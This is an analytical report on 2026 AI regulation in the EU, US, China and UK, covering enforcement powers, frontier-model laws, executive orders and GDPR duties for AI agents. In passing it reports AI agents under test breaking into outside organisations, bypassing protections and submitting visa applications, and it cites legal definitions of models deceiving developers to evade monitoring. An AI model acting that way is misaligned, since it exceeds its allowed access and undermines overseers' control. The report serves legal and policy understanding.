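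In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, which led to a dispute over whether the Act covers testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements.

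Scannell's reading fits the wording better, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and an escape is hardly a supply to customers. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since rules on loss of control make little sense if they do not apply when a developer loses control of an unreleased model. The exemption would not cover tests of a model that is already on sale.

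### Powers since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has four main powers over model providers, which Cornelißen sets out by article:

| Power | What the Commission can do | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue another and then fine it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it | A provider that refuses access risks a fine |
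| Measures (Article 93) | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually follows a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding |
| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Also available for false, incomplete or misleading answers |

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must grant access, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

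Restricting or recalling a model would affect many companies besides its provider. Most agents run on a few model families, so recalling a widely used model could disable many products. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to plan for a switch to a second model. A recall would be far too broad a remedy for a problem with one agent's permissions, and Chapter V gives the Commission no power to order the agent's user to remove a permission.

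### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking about security, outside evaluators' access, and how developers monitor the use of released models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

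Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said the Commission had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had received requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient.

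The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. As of early December 2026, the only publicly known enforcement steps under Chapter V were requests for information. There were no reports of a fine, a restriction or a finding that a provider had broken the rules.

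### Self-regulation and staffing

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for relying on industry to regulate itself. They argue that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Under the code, for example, a developer chooses most of its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable, while having a commercial interest in releasing the model. This arrangement is practical because the developer usually knows the model best, but it works only if someone outside the company can tell when the tests were too easy or the risk limits too generous.

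That depends on the regulator's resources, which the paper also criticises. Overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, and the authors find that governments struggle to provide either. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. A Commission official gave Soares similar numbers: 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 staff in total. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

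News reports differ on whether the Commission's staff expansion has begun. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 additional people as part of an expansion already under way. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, likewise expects about 40 new positions during 2027, in addition to the 71 existing staff in the two units.

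The Commission has defended its capacity, though not in reply to this paper. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, and support from ENISA. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

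This partly answers the criticism about expertise, but developers still set their own acceptance criteria. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A small staff could plausibly supervise a handful of companies closely, but since the Omnibus the AI Office must also supervise those companies' own agents.

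## Developer disclosure and government review before release in the United States and China

The United States has no federal law like Chapter V of the EU AI Act. State laws require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The federal government asks to examine some models before release but has no general power to require this. China requires a review before a service opens to the public, though the review mostly concerns the text the service generates.

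### Who the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

Both laws regulate companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. Neither law places duties on firms that build products on these models or organisations that use them.

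The duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Smaller losses fall outside this definition, even if an AI agent ruins its owner by paying forged invoices.

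### What a developer must publish

A large developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, this document has to describe how the developer:

- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk
- reviews those measures before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside evaluators
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need to run a copy)
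- identifies and responds to safety incidents
- manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round oversight

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details. The RAISE Act's requirements are much the same.

Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report by the day of its release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, lists the usual contents: intended uses, restrictions on use, risk assessments, steps to reduce risk, and any outside involvement. The laws do not require outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both bills included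 this requirement at some stage but lost it before they were signed. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which its legislature passed in 2026.

### Incidents, internal use and employees

The two laws differ more in what happens after something goes wrong.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
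| Main recipient of reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None of its own |
| Register of developers | No | Large developers keep ownership and business details on file with the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

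California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in summer 2026 apparently injured nobody, so a developer could well argue that the law did not require it to report them.

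SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer has told the office of another reasonable schedule. The summaries, which are not public, give the state some warning about models that only the developer's staff can use, but the developer makes the assessment and chooses the method.

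Employees are a second source of information, which is important because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer followed its framework. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also tell these staff about their rights and give them a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

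### Developers set their own limits

SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks say, then makes those frameworks enforceable. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow the framework it published. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test a model's hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. If its engineers then connect the test machines to the internet, the company has broken the law, even though a company that never made this promise could lawfully do the same thing.

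Developers therefore have a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. Publication encourages stronger promises, since customers, journalists and employees can compare one company's promises with another's. The fines alone are unlikely to determine the wording, because the maximum under SB 53 for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold is 0.2% of a year's revenue for each violation.

Neither law determines which mailboxes, accounts or tools a model may reach, and their security duties cover only people's access to the model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes this requirement, and that the more demanding proposals failed while those that mirror existing industry practice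 became law. Laws that mirror existing practice mostly prevent companies from quietly abandoning it.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

The threshold determines which models the state laws cover. Much of SB 53 does not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

A company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer, so a large developer still needs a framework even if its later models fall below the threshold. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reporting only have to cover frontier models. In California, the company could release a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations without a transparency report, even if that model outperformed every model above the threshold. A rich company that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under either law.

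The way SB 53 counts computation may narrow this gap somewhat. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model that looks exempt based on the original run alone may still be covered. Few outsiders could check, since developers rarely publish these numbers.

Like the EU's threshold, this one is easy to apply, so a university or start-up can usually see at once that the law does not cover it. To keep the threshold current, California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can change them. The EU's presumption applies at a threshold ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it. No agency in California or New York has this power, so a highly capable model trained with too little compute to meet the threshold stays outside their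 laws until a legislature acts.

### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government uses a different test, based on what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring review before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly described a process in which developers would release such models only after proving them safe.

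The order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks for much less. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, agencies had 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
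2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair weaknesses early.

The 30-day period comes before release to selected partners, which may happen well before public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework.

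The order's legal basis is the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. He can use that authority to direct federal agencies, but he cannot create duties for private companies without a statute. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer can therefore lawfully refuse to take part at any stage, or release a model without telling the government.

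The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. This explains why the test is narrow. A model that is poor at hacking but good at manipulating people would not qualify, nor would one that often ignores its user's instructions. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot judge where the NSA has set the threshold. In August, just after the deadline for setting up the framework, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticised it as secretive. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed hacking tests could help attackers, but protecting the tests hardly requires hiding which companies take part.

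Under Section 4, which bears more directly on agents, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The section creates no new offence.

### Testing at the Commerce Department

A small division of the Commerce Department also tests models before release. It was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the division is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the division evaluate their models before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

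This testing is voluntary, so a developer can lawfully decline to sign an agreement. CAISI also cannot block a release because of a bad result. It has much less power here than the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

The center's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the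 administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the center's closeness to the president to bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Either could be right. But the center no longer publishes its test results, so a hospital or bank deciding how much access to give an agent cannot use them.

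### The White House accord and its auditors

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

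Under the first layer, companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the closest any American measure described here comes to limiting what an AI system may access. It does not specify whose intent counts, so an agent may be working as intended when it uses a password from its user to enter a system the user has no right to enter.

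The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet seen a model.

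The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. A signatory that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have broken its promise without violating any federal AI law, but it might be liable under consumer-protection law if the promise misled customers. Some developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

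The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, negotiated the dates. Trump announced it on 4 October without explaining what powers it would have (The News International (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A warning from the director of national intelligence may well persuade a company to report, but a task force cannot impose fines unless Congress has given some agency that power.

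| Federal measure | What it asks of developers | Legal basis | Can a developer lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' government access to models with advanced hacking ability | Presidential authority over agencies; expressly voluntary for companies | Yes |
| CAISSI testing | Evaluation before release | Agreements with individual companies | Yes, by not signing |
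| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and board oversight | Signatures of company leaders | Yes |
| SI Force's call for incident reports | Reports of models behaving unexpectedly | No statute that compels reports | Apparently yes |

### Pressure on developers that refuse

The US government can still penalise a company for a lawful refusal, because it is a large customer and has binding powers in related areas. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand over military use of its technology. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that could in theory compel a company to hand over its technology. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company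 a supply-chain risk. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court declined to lift it.

That dispute was about military use, not testing before release, but a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review would presumably still have it in mind.

Export controls give the US government more direct power because they bind companies, and breaking them can lead to heavy penalties. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026, ten days after the voluntary order, the government issued a directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government can therefore restrict who uses a model even though it cannot require a licence to release one at home. Export controls are poorly suited to limiting what agents do, since they depend on the user's nationality and not on the permissions the user grants.

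### The executive order against state laws

The administration has also tried to weaken the state laws that do bind developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

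An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Otherwise the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In March 2026 the White House asked for a federal law to displace state rules it considered burdensome, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

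The order has not stopped states from legislating on frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year with a stricter audit duty than California's or New York's. The threat to funding may have discouraged bills elsewhere, particularly in states that rely on federal grants, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that were never introduced. SB 53 remains binding on developers unless a court or Congress displaces it.

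### China's assessment and filing system

China requires a review before many AI services open to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, have applied since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

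The provider tests its own service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes them to the national office. The procedure is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider that cannot complete it may not legally offer the service. A company whose product calls a model that another company has already filed, such as an agent built on someone else's model, usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

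TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on the assessment, listed 31 risks, required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and set a pass mark of 90% for a sample of the service's answers. Most of the risks concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. In the United States, EO 14409's tests measure hacking ability and SB 53 concerns mass casualties, so a model could easily pass in one country and cause concern in the other.

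The Chinese measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company's internal invoice agent would therefore need no filing, nor would an unreleased model that a developer uses for its own research. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess their internal use of such unreleased models.

The 2023 measures do not mention agents, tools or permissions. A personal assistant could answer every test question acceptably and still have far more access to its user's mailbox than its task requires. China's Personal Information Protection Law is more relevant to such access because it restricts the collection of personal data to the minimum necessary for its purpose.

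## Data protection law and access to personal information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has a rule similar to China's that companies may collect only the personal data they need. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both laws cover any information about an identifiable person. Reading, copying and sending all count as processing, so an agent that opens an email processes the personal data of the sender and of everyone the email mentions. The laws' basic principles apply to all processing, whether the agent ranks job applicants or only books meetings.

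In January 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined how the UK GDPR applies to AI agents. Most of the analysis in its *Data protection and privacy risks* should also hold in the EU, because the UK GDPR and the EU GDPR still share most of their text.

### Who is responsible

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. A processor handles data for a controller, on its instructions and under a contract. When a company connects an agent to its staff's email, files and calendars, the company is normally the controller and the agent's supplier is a processor. If the supplier also uses the emails to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

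An AI agent is neither a controller nor a processor. The UK Information Commissioner's Office writes that agents are not legal entities, and that an organisation stays responsible even if it blames the agent for an error. The regulator accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

The roles are less clear when the supplier has made choices that its customer cannot see or change. The ICO consulted on this problem in *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, the ICO eventually took the view that companies using a closed model may lack meaningful control over the processing, and that joint controllership could deal with this. Joint controllers divide the duties between them, and an affected person can exercise their rights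 against either. A small firm may struggle to get a large AI company to accept that arrangement.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who lets an assistant sort their private mail therefore has no duties as a controller, even though the assistant reads what friends and relatives wrote. The company that supplies the assistant still has to comply.

### Legal basis and purpose

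A controller needs one of six legal bases for processing. Consent works poorly for a mailbox because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, and they cannot consent on behalf of the people who write to them. Most companies would probably rely on legitimate interests, which applies only if the company has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh it. Saving time on scheduling is a genuine interest, but reading a whole mailbox is probably not necessary for it if the agent could check a calendar instead.

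The company must also specify its purpose in advance, and any later use must be compatible with that purpose. The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks from agents, since a company may be tempted to choose one that covers every task an agent might take on. "Helping staff work efficiently" would cover almost anything. "Arranging meetings with customers" is much better, because an auditor could see that an agent's search for salary records had nothing to do with it.

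### Data minimisation

Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The ICO concludes that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in future. It equates managing an agent's access to personal data with least privilege. Data protection law therefore gives least privilege a firmer basis than the AI Act does and applies it to far more agents, but only where personal data is involved.

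The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply the rule. Many wanted users to choose at the start which information and systems an agent may access for a given purpose. Some suggested users could grant more access once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give the agent wide access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results.

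Data protection law limits access to what is necessary for a purpose, so there is some case for wide access where an agent might fail without enough context. But data is not necessary just because it would improve performance. A company would struggle to justify letting a scheduling agent read ten years of correspondence to avoid a few clashes. The case is strongest for a general personal assistant, because its purpose is open-ended. The ICO points out that such an assistant may need a person's messages, calendar, accounts and perhaps identity documents, which concentrates a lot of information with one supplier.

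The ICO mentions several technical controls that can narrow an agent's access: choosing tools and databases carefully, masking personal details, and having the agent ask for human permission before it opens personal information. For scheduling, a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy" would remove most of the problem.

### Security and impact assessments

Controllers must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of personal data, so the duty covers an agent that deletes a customer database as well as one that leaks it. It also covers attacks through the agent, and the ICO gives the examples of an attacker who distorts an agent's goals or plants false data in its memory.

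A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The assessment describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. An agent that reads every employee's mail would very likely require an assessment, while one that sees only when employees are free or busy might not.

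An assessment made beforehand is of limited use if staff keep finding new tasks for the agent. The ICO warns that employees who experiment may soon be processing personal data in ways nobody anticipated, and that some agents last only as long as one task. A company's data protection officer, who monitors compliance, may never hear of them. The ICO suggests that companies may need a separate system to monitor agents' logs and step in. It is not sure that people will be able to supervise a growing number of agents without one.

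### A scheduling agent and a medical detail

Suppose a British engineering company lets an agent schedule meetings for its staff and, for convenience, gives it access to their full mailboxes. An employee asks the agent to arrange a meeting with Tom, who works for a customer. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a message in which one of Tom's colleagues mentions that Tom has chemotherapy on Thursdays. It picks a Friday and sends the details to an outside booking service with the note "Not Thursday, Tom has chemotherapy." The service emails the note to all eight people invited.

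| Step | Main rule engaged | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| The company grants access to full mailboxes | Data minimisation; data protection by design; impact assessment | Permission settings, the assessment, and the reasons for rejecting calendar-only access |
| The agent searches for Tom and opens the message | Legal basis; purpose limitation | The stated purpose, the legitimate-interests analysis, and a log of searches and opened messages |
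| The model uses the medical detail to pick a day | Extra conditions for health data | The text sent to the model, and tests of any filter for sensitive details |
| The agent sends the note to the booking service | Data minimisation; confidentiality | The exact outgoing request, and the contract with the service |
| The service emails all eight guests | Confidentiality; duties after a data breach | Delivery records, the time the company found out, and its assessment of the risk to Tom |
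| The agent stores the detail for future bookings | Storage limitation; accuracy | The contents of its memory, and the deletion schedule |

Article 9 treats health data as a special category, along with data on religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and some other matters. Processing it is lawful only if there is an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of conditions also applies. Explicit consent is one of those conditions, but nobody asked Tom for his, and none of the others obviously fits.

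The ban on processing sensitive data may apply even if the company never wanted medical information. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the ban covers the whole set. Applying this literally to mailboxes would threaten ordinary email search, and regulators have not gone that far. British courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it. The ICO takes a more practical approach, asking organisations to assess whether their agent could use or infer special category data. If it could, they must have a valid condition for processing it and tell people about the possibility, or they can restrict the agent technically.

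The outgoing note is the clearest violation. A human assistant might also have read the message, but the booking service needed only a date and a guest list. A filter on outgoing requests, or a booking tool without a free-text field, would have kept the detail inside the company. Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

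Under the accountability principle, the company must be able to show that it complied. A log that records only "meeting booked" would not show which message the agent opened or what it sent. A more detailed log would, but it would also contain another copy of Tom's medical information, so the company would have to limit access to the log and delete it on schedule.

### Automated decisions

Moving a meeting to Friday does not seriously affect Tom, but stricter rules would apply if the customer's own agent removed him from the project because he was often unavailable.

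In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on explicit consent. AI agents make it harder to say which step is the decision, because one agent may gather records, another may score them and an employee may click "approve". In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit-rating company, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. A company probably cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends.

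The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. According to CMS's *UK data protection*, companies can now rely on legitimate interests for automated decisions that involve no special category data. They must tell people about the decisions, let people contest them, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for special category data, so the UK rules would still restrict an agent that used information about Tom's treatment to decide whether he stays on a project.

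The change moves much of the protection from before the decision to after it, when people may lack the information they need to object. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might gather data from a vast number of sources and draw its own inferences, which could make it very difficult for the tenant to trace the original error and have it corrected.

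### The UK regulators in 2026

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Canada's Cohere, China's DeepSeek and Britain's Stability AI. The changes should give people clearer information about how their data is used and better ways to exercise their rights, and the developers' safeguards should face tougher checks. xAI was also part of the programme until the ICO opened a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot. That investigation was still under way in October.

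The ICO also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The consultant Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that these were enquiries and commitments, and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

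In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. Compliance is hard partly because developers train models on huge collections of text about people they have no contact with. They cannot easily inform all these people, or remove one person's details from a finished model. This does not excuse a company that gives an agent too much access, because the company can block the agent from a mailbox, or delete an entry from the agent's memory, without retraining anything.

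The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents at the same time, to inform guidance and a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that the code will cover AI and automated decisions and concerns organisations that use AI as well as developers. Breaking the code will not be unlawful in itself, but the ICO and the courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant. The ICO has also promised guidance on how agents can comply with the UK GDPR, according to Local Government Lawyer.

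The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom have joined the ICO in work on personal agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents and what each regulator is already doing. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market. Neither document creates new legal duties. Cooperation should help with an agent that reads mail, compares prices and makes payments, since each regulator is responsible for only part of what such an agent does.

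Ministers may still change the law. The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence that ran from July to September, acknowledges that agents "highlight tensions with our existing data regulation". It asks whether the categories of controller and processor will remain suitable, and how organisations define, control and document the authority they delegate to agents. The answers could lead to more guidance, targeted changes or fundamental reform.

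### The EU's proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a bill separate from the Omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. In July 2026, the UK Government still described the amendments as proposed. They will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

The Commission's text would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to a balancing test. It would also create a new exception for special category data that remains in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep it out. That exception might cover the scheduling agent coming across Tom's treatment, but it would not cover the note, because the company would still have to keep such data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

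The most disputed change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities urged legislators to reject it. The change would make little difference to most mailboxes, because they contain many names.

### Privacy law in the United States

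The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Separate federal laws protect certain records, such as those of hospitals, banks and government agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. For example, the commission can act against a company that lets its agent read private messages after promising not to. If the company made no such promise, the commission would have to show that the access was unfair, which usually means proving substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid.

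About twenty US states had general consumer privacy laws in force by the start of 2026. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Many also limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. Companies can disclose broad purposes, so this limit gives them more room than the GDPR does. Maryland's law is stricter and limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service the consumer asked for.

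Most of these laws cover only companies above a certain size, and nearly all exclude people acting as employees or business contacts, as Tom was in the scheduling example. The main exception is California's Consumer Privacy Act, which also protects employees, job applicants and business contacts. But people can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, and state authorities enforce the rest.

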